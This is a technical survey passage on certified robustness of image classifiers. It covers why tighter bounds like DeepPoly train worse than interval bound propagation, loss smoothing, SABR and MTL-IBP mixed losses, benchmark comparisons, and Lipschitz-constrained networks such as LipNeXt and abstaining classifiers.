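
hBox treats linear layers exactly but uses plain intervals for uncertain ReLUs. DeepZ encloses each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines. Across six combinations of data set and network, IBP came first in five, and CROWN-IBP beat it narrowly in the sixth. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training.

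Part of the paradox comes from imperfect optimisation. hBox bounds are never looser than interval bounds, so on any given network hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. With the best weights for IBP, hBox would therefore certify at least as many images. In the experiment, hBox training ended three points lower than IBP training, so gradient descent must have missed better weights.

### Jumps and bends in the loss

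Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity, which a network with one adjustable weight w can show:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1.

DeepPoly's lower bound for an uncertain ReLU is either zero or the ReLU's input, depending here on w. When w is between −1 and 0, DeepPoly uses zero, and the lower bound on y is 1. When w is between 0 and 1, it uses the input, and the lower bound on y is w. The bound on y therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero.

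Suppose we train to lower this bound, starting at w = 0.25 with steps of 0.1. The weight moves to 0.15, 0.05 and then −0.05, where the bound jumps to 1 and its gradient is zero. Training stops there, at the worst bound so far, and the jump could not be predicted from the earlier gradients. The interval bound is 1 for all these weights, and 1 is also the true minimum of y. In a large network, every uncertain ReLU can cause such a jump.

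The second property is sensitivity. If the first layer's weights all move along a line, each interval bound changes as a piecewise linear function of the distance moved. DeepZ and DeepPoly divide by quantities that depend on the weights, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons per layer, their degree can reach 60,000. Such functions can have many local minima. DeepZ has no jumps, but it is highly sensitive, which could explain its poor result.

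These are correlations across five methods that differ in many ways. A more controlled experiment started from IBP and loosened its bounds before each ReLU. One version always widened the interval by 1.5 on each side. Other versions widened it by a varying amount of at most 1.5, which jumped as the weights changed. Their bounds were strictly tighter, but their losses were discontinuous. The tighter bounds helped when there were few jumps, giving a certified accuracy of 79.6 per cent, compared with 77.3 for the constant widening. When jumps were very frequent, certified accuracy fell to 11.3 per cent, about what a network scores by giving every digit the same label.

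### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local minima cause the paradox, smoothing the loss should weaken it. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replaced the loss L(w) with its average over randomly perturbed weights,

L_σ(w) = E[L(w + σz)],

where the entries of z are independent standard normal numbers. They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable even when L is not, provided that L does not grow too fast. To minimise it, they evaluated the loss at 128 pairs of opposite random perturbations and moved the weights in the directions that lowered it. The next table gives certified accuracies in per cent for a small three-layer network, which an external verifier checked after training.

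| Data and permitted change | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beats IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse, because 128 random directions give only a crude estimate of the gradient. Smoothed DeepPoly does better than IBP with ordinary gradients for the smaller changes and worse for the larger ones. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large changes need the stronger restrictions that IBP places on a network. They leave open whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

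A variant of smoothing that needs less computation averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.2 to 54.9 per cent. IBP reached 45.4 per cent, so DeepPoly's tighter bounds gave higher accuracy here even without smoothing, and looser bounds do not always train better networks. Although this kind of smoothing only doubles the computation, DeepPoly needed too much computation to train the seven-layer network that most recent work uses.

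### Mixing an abstract loss with an attack

Another way to reduce IBP's restrictions is to keep its well-behaved loss but apply it to fewer inputs, or give it less weight. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, took the first route with SABR. For a permitted change of ε and a chosen ratio λ between 0 and 1, each training step works as follows:

1. Search the full box around the image for an input with a high loss.
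2. Move that input, if necessary, until it lies within (1 − λ)ε of the original image in every pixel.
3. Compute the interval loss on a box of radius λε around the result.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. If the search finds 0.6, the centre moves to 0.59 and the small box runs from 0.58 to 0.60, while the full box runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP, and letting λ approach 0 gives adversarial training.

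Shrinking the box reduces the interval excess more than proportionally. In trained networks, most ReLUs receive negative inputs and return zero. A narrow interval around a negative input usually stays below zero, so the ReLU maps all of it to zero, but a wide one can extend above zero, and that part passes through. Müller and colleagues prove that when most inputs are negative, the average interval radius after a ReLU layer grows faster than the radius before it. They also compared the gradient of each method's training loss with that of the ordinary loss on clean images. The cosine similarity was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP, so SABR's updates conflict less with accuracy.

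The second route is a weighted sum. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call it MTL-IBP:

L_mix = α · L_abs + (1 − α) · L_adv.

L_abs is the interval loss on the full box, and L_adv is the loss at an input found by an attack. Two other methods combine them differently: CC-IBP mixes the network's output scores before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the two losses. All three methods gave similar results after tuning. On the reduced ImageNet with 1,000 classes, Exp-IBP reached 22.7 per cent accuracy and 13.3 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 16.2 and 8.7 per cent for the loss-fusion network of Xu and colleagues.

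The best α depends on the size of the permitted change. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs for MTL-IBP with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255. They also found that matching the training loss as closely as possible to the true worst-case loss did not produce the best networks, contrary to a common belief. The best networks were trained with losses above a verifier's estimate of the worst-case loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

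### Why the mixed loss no longer proves anything

The true worst-case loss L* lies between the two parts of the mixture:

L_adv ≤ L* ≤ L_abs.

The mixed loss L_mix also lies between L_adv and L_abs, but it can be above or below L*. Take a classifier with two classes, for which a loss above ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means a wrong answer. If L_adv = 0.2, L* = 0.9, L_abs = 20 and α = 0.005, then L_mix is about 0.30, which is below ln 2 even though the network misclassifies the worst input.

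An extremely low L_mix would still prove that the correct class wins throughout an image's box, because L_abs can't exceed L_mix/α. With the usual classification loss, L_abs below ln 2 is enough for this proof, so at α = 0.005 the image's L_mix would have to be below 0.0035. A low SABR loss can't prove this, because it covers only a small box inside the full one. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 input values and λ = 0.05, the small box fills only about 10⁻³⁹⁹⁷ of the full box.

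The proof therefore has to come from an external verifier after training, and how much can be proved depends on the verifier's strength. For the published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, a low-compute verifier proved robustness for 51.35 per cent of test images, and a stronger one that also splits the problem into cases proved it for 63.24 per cent. Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern in SABR. With λ = 1, weak and strong verifiers gave nearly the same result, but as λ shrank, interval bounds soon proved very little.

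Adding some interval loss still makes verification much easier, because it leaves fewer uncertain ReLUs, each of which the verifier may have to split into cases. Over the whole box at 2/255, interval bounds left 65.5 per cent of ReLUs uncertain after adversarial training, 3.7 per cent after SABR and 1.2 per cent after IBP.

### Fair comparisons

Much of the reported progress in certified training came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned old ones. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) implemented the main methods in one program, corrected batch normalisation errors in earlier code, and tuned every method systematically. Most methods improved, including the old ones. The table shows MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy, in percentage points.

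| Data and permitted change | Lead in original publications | Lead in CTBench |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

For large changes, the lead almost vanishes. For small ones most of it survives, so the mixtures are a real advance there.

A single pair of accuracies per method can still mislead, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared whole trade-off curves. Each curve contains the settings for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. An automatic search tried 300 settings per method and benchmark, using fast verifiers to estimate certified accuracy. A stronger verifier then checked selected networks on the curve, spending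 up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks appeared on the best curves. SABR did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy was high. At 8/255, all four methods contributed networks to the best curves, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were best for users who put ordinary accuracy first.

The search also found an exception to the paradox. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, whose bounds are usually tighter than IBP's, reached 60.9 per cent certified accuracy, almost five points more than IBP. The best settings at 2/255 gave more weight to the tighter bounds at the end of training, while those at 8/255 had moved almost entirely to the looser interval bounds by then. Together with the smoothing experiments, this suggests that loose bounds have a clear advantage mainly for large changes to the input.

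In these comparisons, as in most of the field, researchers tune settings on the test images. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images instead, every curve at 2/255 was worse. Published accuracies are therefore somewhat too high as predictions for new images. Verification also takes a long time. Checking the MTL-IBP networks on the 2/255 curve took 1,311 hours, though a limit of 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left the curve unchanged.

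### Current accuracy

The newest gains come from using an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a student network of the same design. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss in the MTL-IBP formula with a term that trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. The interval loss still uses the true label. An earlier method, CC-DIST, is similar, but its student copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities.

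The next table lists accuracy and certified accuracy in per cent. The rows for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from the search by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, which lists two settings for each method. The table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The ordinary accuracies come from CTBench, and the other rows come from the distillation paper.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified |
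|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 | – | 91.3 | – | 48.0 | – |
| Adversarial (teacher) | 88.7 | ≈ 0 | 73.6 | ≈ 0 | 46.8 | ≈ 0 |
| IBP | 69.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 | 60.9 | 52.5 | 34.4 | 30.8 | 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 35.0 | 40.6 | 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 39.8 | 30.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 |
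| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 | 25.7 | 18.2 |

The ≈ 0 entries mean that the verifier verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. SortNet, whose architecture limits how far its outputs can move, is clearly the best of these methods at 8/255. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 among the ReLU networks, but its lead is too small to settle the ranking, since the methods were tuned differently and repeated runs can vary by up to half a point. On TinyImageNet, the distillation paper compares AD-CERT with the CTBench result for MTL-IBP, 27.7 per cent. The better-tuned MTL-IBP in the table scores higher than both.

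At 2/255, certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten to twelve points, and the verifier can prove robustness for about 65 of every 100 test images. At 8/255, a change of about 3 per cent of the brightness range, the best ReLU networks misclassify almost half of the clean images. Their certified accuracy has barely changed since 2021, when IBP reached 35.0 per cent.

A stronger verifier could add at most 0.9 points to AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 8/255. The verifier proved 35.8 per cent, and known attacks reduce the network's accuracy to 36.7 per cent. Almost all the unproved images are misclassified even without an attack or have a known counterexample, so larger gains at this perturbation size require a different network. At 2/255, better verification could add up to 3.3 points.

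### What interval bounds can express

Despite the low accuracies, interval bounds don't in principle rule out good networks. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and others that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that training can find them or that they are small.

Exact interval bounds are a stricter demand, which ReLU networks cannot meet even for the function |x|. If a ReLU network computes |x| and its input ranges over a very small interval from −a to b around zero, each ReLU is always on, always off, or exactly at its switching point when x = 0. In all three cases, the distance from a neuron's value at x = 0 to its interval bound is a fixed non-negative multiple of a plus a fixed non-negative multiple of b. The upper bound on the output is therefore pa + qb,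 with p and q fixed. A sound upper bound must be at least the true maximum, which is a when b = 0 and b when a = 0, so p and q are both at least 1. On the interval from −a to a, the bound is then at least 2a, while the true maximum is a.

A larger network can make this error as small as desired. For x between −1 and 1, |x| is the sum of 100 slices,

|x| = Σₖ min(0.01, ReLU(x − 0.01k) + ReLU(−x − 0.01k)), with k = 0, …, 99.

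Interval analysis can overestimate the inner sum, but the minimum caps each slice at 0.01, so the total bound is at most 0.005 too high on any interval between −1 and 1. This construction uses three ReLUs per slice, or 300 in total, whereas ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) uses two. Halving the error doubles the number of slices.

A construction that treats each region separately becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 regions for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 10³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. A trained network may be more compact, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

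Linear bounds handle |x| better. DeepPoly's upper lines for the two ReLUs add up to exactly the right maximum on every interval. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that convex bounds, which enclose the possible values in a set without dents or holes, are incomplete, meaning that they cannot give exact results for every network, however much computation they use. This is true even of bounds that describe several neurons jointly, which are more powerful than bounds on each ReLU separately.

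A small example shows how the excess arises. Let q₁ = ReLU(x) and q₂ = ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1, and let the next layer compute

y = q₁ − ReLU(q₁ − q₂),

which is the smaller of q₁ and q₂. One of the two is always zero, so y is always zero. The possible pairs (q₁, q₂) form two line segments that meet at a right angle. The smallest convex set around them is a triangle that also contains (0.5, 0.5), where y would be 0.5. An analysis that passes this triangle to the next layer cannot prove that y is zero.

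The paper also proves that multi-neuron bounds become complete if the analysis can replace the network with an equivalent one or split the input region into convex pieces. Either change works in the example: the analysis could use an equivalent network that returns zero directly, or it could split the input at x = 0, so that one of the two ReLUs is off in each half and the bound on y is exact.

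## What can a network guarantee by limiting how fast its output changes?

The architecture of SortNet, which had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the last comparison, limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. Such a limit holds whatever weights training finds. It also makes a single run of the network enough to prove robustness around the input, without an external verifier.

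### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the vector of scores by at most 0.3.

Most Lipschitz networks use Euclidean distance, while the robustness results above let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount. A Euclidean limit restricts the overall size of the change, which can be spread over many pixels or concentrated in a few. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2/255 × √3072, or about 111/255.

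The constants of successive layers multiply. If the first two layers have constants L₁ and L₂, two inputs a distance d apart are at most L₁d apart after the first layer and L₂L₁d apart after the second. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. A ReLU has constant 1.

The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, and for ordinary weights it is usually far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 10 × 10 = 100. The product would be exact only if each layer stretched most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

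*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a product bound above ten million for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, while a search for the steepest slope near each test image gave an average of only about 96. Tighter bounds exist but take much more computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. The tighter bounds it studies use semidefinite programming, and the computation they require grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

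Orthogonal weights avoid the problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector x, because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖². No direction stretches more than any other, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a true constant of 1, and the product of its layers' constants is also 1, at any depth.

### From a score margin to a protected radius

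Take a classifier with Lipschitz constant 1, and let m be the margin by which the winning score exceeds the runner-up. To change the answer, a perturbation has to close this gap. The shortest change to the scores that does so lowers the winner by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2, and its length is

√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2.

If a network's scores can't move further than its input does, and the top score exceeds the second-highest by m, then no perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the answer. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, this limit is m/(√2 · L).

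Researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. A margin of 0.5 guarantees the answer within a radius of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, which is enough for 72/255 but not for 108/255. Certifying the answer at 108/255 would require a margin of about 0.6.

Scaling up the scores doesn't change the radius, because it multiplies m and L by the same factor (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026, *LiST*).

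### Ways to keep weights orthogonal

An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal weight matrix W slightly non-orthogonal. One remedy is to add a penalty on WᵀW − I to the loss, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that in practice this only brings the weights close to orthogonality. Like other penalties, it therefore doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds.

A stricter method lets training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and computes W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Two common formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A:

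- The Cayley transform is W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.
- The matrix exponential is W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The exponential of A is orthogonal because its transpose is the exponential of −A, which is its inverse. In the 2 × 2 case, A has zeros on the diagonal and a and −a in the other two corners, so a is the only free number. The exponential rotates the plane by a radians, and the Cayley transform rotates it by 2 · arctan a. With a = 1, the rotations are about 57 and 90 degrees. Every value of a gives a rotation, so the matrix stays orthogonal throughout training.

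Both formulas add computation to every training step. The Cayley transform needs a matrix inverse, and the exponential is an infinite series that a program has to cut short. Orthogonal convolutions are harder because they have to preserve the length of the whole image. Some methods convert the image into frequencies with a Fourier transform and apply the Cayley transform to a separate small matrix at each frequency. Good software can keep the slowdown small. The library *Orthogonium* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 10 per cent compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

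A third approach works on W directly. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and training can move along this surface. If G is the gradient of the loss and η the step size, the update is

W ← W · exp(−η · (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2).

The matrix in the exponent changes sign when transposed, so its exponential is orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal.

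### Why these networks avoid plain ReLU layers

A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it can reduce it to zero, as when it maps both −1 and −3 to 0. Losing distance between inputs reduces the margins that a network can produce.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers can overestimate the constant of the whole network. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches lengths by √2, and the layer that adds the two results can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, but |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. Scaling both layers down to constant 1 leaves |x|/2, which has half the margin.

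Many Lipschitz networks therefore use MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs and returns the larger and the smaller of each pair. Sorting reorders the values without discarding any. Residual layers, which add their input back to their output, are an alternative. Brau and colleagues list a type that can compute x − 2 · ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has Lipschitz constant 1.

### LipNeXt

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had no more than 32 million weights and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion weights by reducing the computation needed for orthogonal training and removing convolutions.

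The training method uses the manifold update but usually approximates the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series. Large networks need small training steps, so the matrix A in the exponent is usually small. If its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, the program uses only I + A + A²/2. For larger norms it adds one or two more terms, and at a norm of 1 or more it computes the full exponential.

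The shortest version can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. The stretch factor is √(1 + a⁴/4), where a is the angle in radians by which A alone would rotate, and a is at most 0.05/√2. Such errors could add up over thousands of updates, so the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. To stabilise training, it also goes back a few steps at regular intervals and repeats only half of the movement since then. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, certified accuracy was 73.2 per cent with both measures, 72.3 without replacing the matrices and 72.4 without halving the movement.

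LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. At each position in the image, the network holds a list of values, one per channel. A shift moves one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, one sixteenth down, one sixteenth left and one sixteenth right, and leaves the rest in place. Values that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Each block of the network works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to every position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
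2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, apply the shift, and multiply by Rᵀ.
3. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix M and add offsets.
4. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the others unchanged.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so every block has a constant of at most 1. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent, because the network could not combine information from neighbouring positions. Shifting all the channels also lowered accuracy, to 79.0 per cent.

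Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution slides a k × k grid of numbers, the kernel, over the image. It preserves the distance between every two images if and only if the kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then shifts the image, and also flips its sign if the entry is −1.

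A shift preserves distances because it only reorders the values. Conversely, a convolution that preserves distances must have a kernel that is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel had two or more non-zero entries, a copy could be shifted so that its first non-zero entry lined up with the original's last and no other non-zero entries overlapped. The product of those two entries would not be zero, so the copy would not be perpendicular to the original.

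This argument requires an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, a condition that the published theorem omits. On a 3 × 3 image, a kernel whose only non-zero row is −1/3, 2/3, 2/3 preserves every distance but isn't a shift. The omission doesn't affect LipNeXt's guarantee, which relies only on shifts preserving distances.

### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii. The table gives accuracy and certified accuracy in per cent, with two earlier Lipschitz networks for comparison.

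| Network | Weights | Accuracy, 36/255 | Certified | Accuracy, radius 1 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The improvement is largest at radius 1, where LipNeXt more than doubles LiResNet's accuracy and raises certified accuracy by 8.2 points. At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many weights as the BRONet trained on extra, computer-generated images, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher. LipNeXt was not trained on such images in this comparison. On CIFAR-10, adding them to the training data raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-weight LipNeXt at 36/255 from 73.2 to 79.2 per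 cent.

LipNeXt also trains quickly for its size. An epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-weight version, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has about a twelfth as many weights.

LipNeXt's ImageNet results (January 2026) still seem to be the best for a Lipschitz network. *LiST* (July 2026) tests its method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet instead of ImageNet.

### More width and more depth

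To study scaling, Hu and colleagues trained smaller networks on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1. They varied the width at a fixed depth of 32 layers and the depth at a fixed width of 2,048. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Width | Accuracy | Certified | Depth | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
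| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Each row has about twice as many weights as the one above it, whether the network is made wider or deeper. Beyond the middle row, quadrupling the number of weights adds 3.8 points of certified accuracy when done by widening the network, but only 0.6 when done by deepening it.

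A further experiment compared networks of different depths, all with about one billion weights. Certified accuracy was highest at 32 layers, at 30.0 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent at eight layers and 28.9 per cent at 128. The last network in the table has the same width and depth as this 128-layer network, but it reached only 26.8 per cent. Because two runs of the same design differed by about two points, the smaller differences between depths are not reliable.

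Certified accuracy in LipNeXt kept rising up to 64 layers, whereas under IBP the certified share of training images peaked at seven layers. The two results are not directly comparable because the experiments used different images, norms and radii. Theory still suggests that depth affects the two methods differently, because the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays at 1 no matter how many orthogonal layers a network has, while interval bounds usually loosen with each layer.

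### What holds for all weights

The guarantee for all weights is a bound on change:

for every w and all x, x′: ‖f_w(x) − f_w(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

It follows that the answer at any input x is stable within a radius of m/√2, where m is the margin at x. This is true of an untrained network as well, and of images unlike any in the training data. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed program needs separate treatment.)

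The architecture does not guarantee that m is large at any given input, or that the answer is correct. A network that gives "cat" a score of 10 and every other class a score of 0, whatever the image, meets the bound. Each of its answers, right or wrong, has a certified radius of about 7.1.

Training therefore has to produce the margins. A common method subtracts √2 · ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, where ε is the radius to certify. Training then keeps increasing an image's margin until it is comfortably larger than this amount.

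For other specifications, the bound must be combined with checks at chosen points. Suppose that at one point in the region of φ₃, the ACAS Xu property for head-on encounters, the network scores a turn m higher than "clear of conflict". If the network is 1-Lipschitz, φ₃ then holds throughout a ball of radius m/√2 around that point. Proving the whole property would require covering the region with such balls, and whether this is possible depends on the trained weights.

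### Networks that abstain

No useful classifier can be robust at every input, because its answer has to change somewhere. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson solve this by letting the network abstain near the boundaries between classes. They call a network globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one.

Their construction adds one more score to the network's output. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · r, where r is the radius to protect. If the extra score is the highest, the network abstains. For example, if the winner scores 2.0 and the runner-up 1.5, the same margin of 0.5 as before, the extra score is about 1.90 for r = 72/255, so the network answers. For r = 108/255 it is about 2.10, so the network abstains.

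Setting r = ε/2 is enough for global robustness at distance ε. If two inputs within ε of each other both receive labels, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. Both certificates cover the midpoint, so both labels must match the label there. This proves a property of every pair of inputs that Katz and colleagues could verify only for small networks. A network that always abstains also has this property, so the share of inputs that receive an answer matters as much as the guarantee.

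Training treats abstention as one more class that is never the right answer, which encourages the network to produce correct answers and large margins. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson used ordinary weights instead of orthogonal ones and computed the product of spectral norms. Because the loss depended on this product, training kept it small and fairly close to the true Lipschitz constant. For a CIFAR-10 network, the product was 15.8, and a search showed that the true constant was at least 11.0. The network was 77.0 per cent accurate, with a certified accuracy of 58.4 per cent at 36/255. If they could have proved that the constant was 11.0, certified accuracy would have been about 64 per cent.

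The guarantee requires a true upper bound on each spectral norm. The usual algorithm, the power method, approaches the norm from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so it is safe to stop at any time.

The network certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and picks the most common label, reached a higher certified accuracy of 64.2 per cent, but it took over ten hours and each of its certificates has a small probability of being wrong.

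Abstaining whenever the top scores are close can be too strict if several classes are nearly interchangeable. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) therefore extends the method to networks that guarantee a set of top classes instead of a single label.

The same bound applies to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) computes a radius for each pixel within which its label cannot change, then uses these radii to limit how many labels one perturbation could change. If every pixel has a radius of 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.5 can change at most 25 labels, because 25 × 0.1² = 0.5². The true number may be lower, because the calculation includes changes to the scores that no real input could cause. The method was about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing.

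### Does the limit make networks less capable?

A 1-Lipschitz network can make the same classification decisions as an unrestricted network, though it is more limited in predicting quantities and can't even compute 2x. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show this for classification in *Pay attention to your loss*. Dividing all the scores of a network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that picks the same class as the original network for every input. As a demonstration, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels.

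This answers the objection about accuracy but not the one about robustness, since dividing the scores also divides the margins. If the decision boundary passes very close to the images, their certified radii are tiny. Some of this lack of robustness is unavoidable. If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can be correct on both and robust at radius ε around each.

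Béthune and colleagues attribute much of 1-Lipschitz networks' poor reputation to the loss function. The usual classification loss keeps falling as scores grow, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't make its scores arbitrarily large. With the default settings, training may therefore give up accuracy on difficult examples to gain larger margins on easy ones. Multiplying the scores by a suitable constant inside the loss shifts the balance towards accuracy. After such tuning, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, counting correct predictions regardless of their certified radius.

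Chiron and colleagues automate this choice by adjusting the permitted constant L during training. After each epoch, they compare the network's confidence with how often it is right on separate images. They lower L if the network is overconfident and raise it if the network is underconfident. A low L favours robustness and a high L favours accuracy, so this procedure picks a compromise between them without removing the conflict.

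Another objection is that a single Lipschitz constant must cover the whole input space, so steepness far from any real image reduces the certified radius everywhere. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove that, in principle, a global constant need not certify fewer points. Suppose a classifier is provably robust at radius ε around each of a finite set of points. Any two of these points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. A new classifier can then place its boundary halfway between the nearest points of different classes and use the distance to that boundary as its score. This score has Lipschitz constant 1 and exceeds ε at every point in the set, so it certifies all of them. The proof does not show that training will find such a function.

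A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers may not be able to represent every 1-Lipschitz function. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks with sorting activations can approximate any such function with a single output, but their proof uses a non-Euclidean distance. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for residual networks with ReLUs, provided they can be as wide and deep as necessary. It also states an extension to several outputs, which multi-class classifiers need, although Brau and colleagues still describe the general case as unknown.

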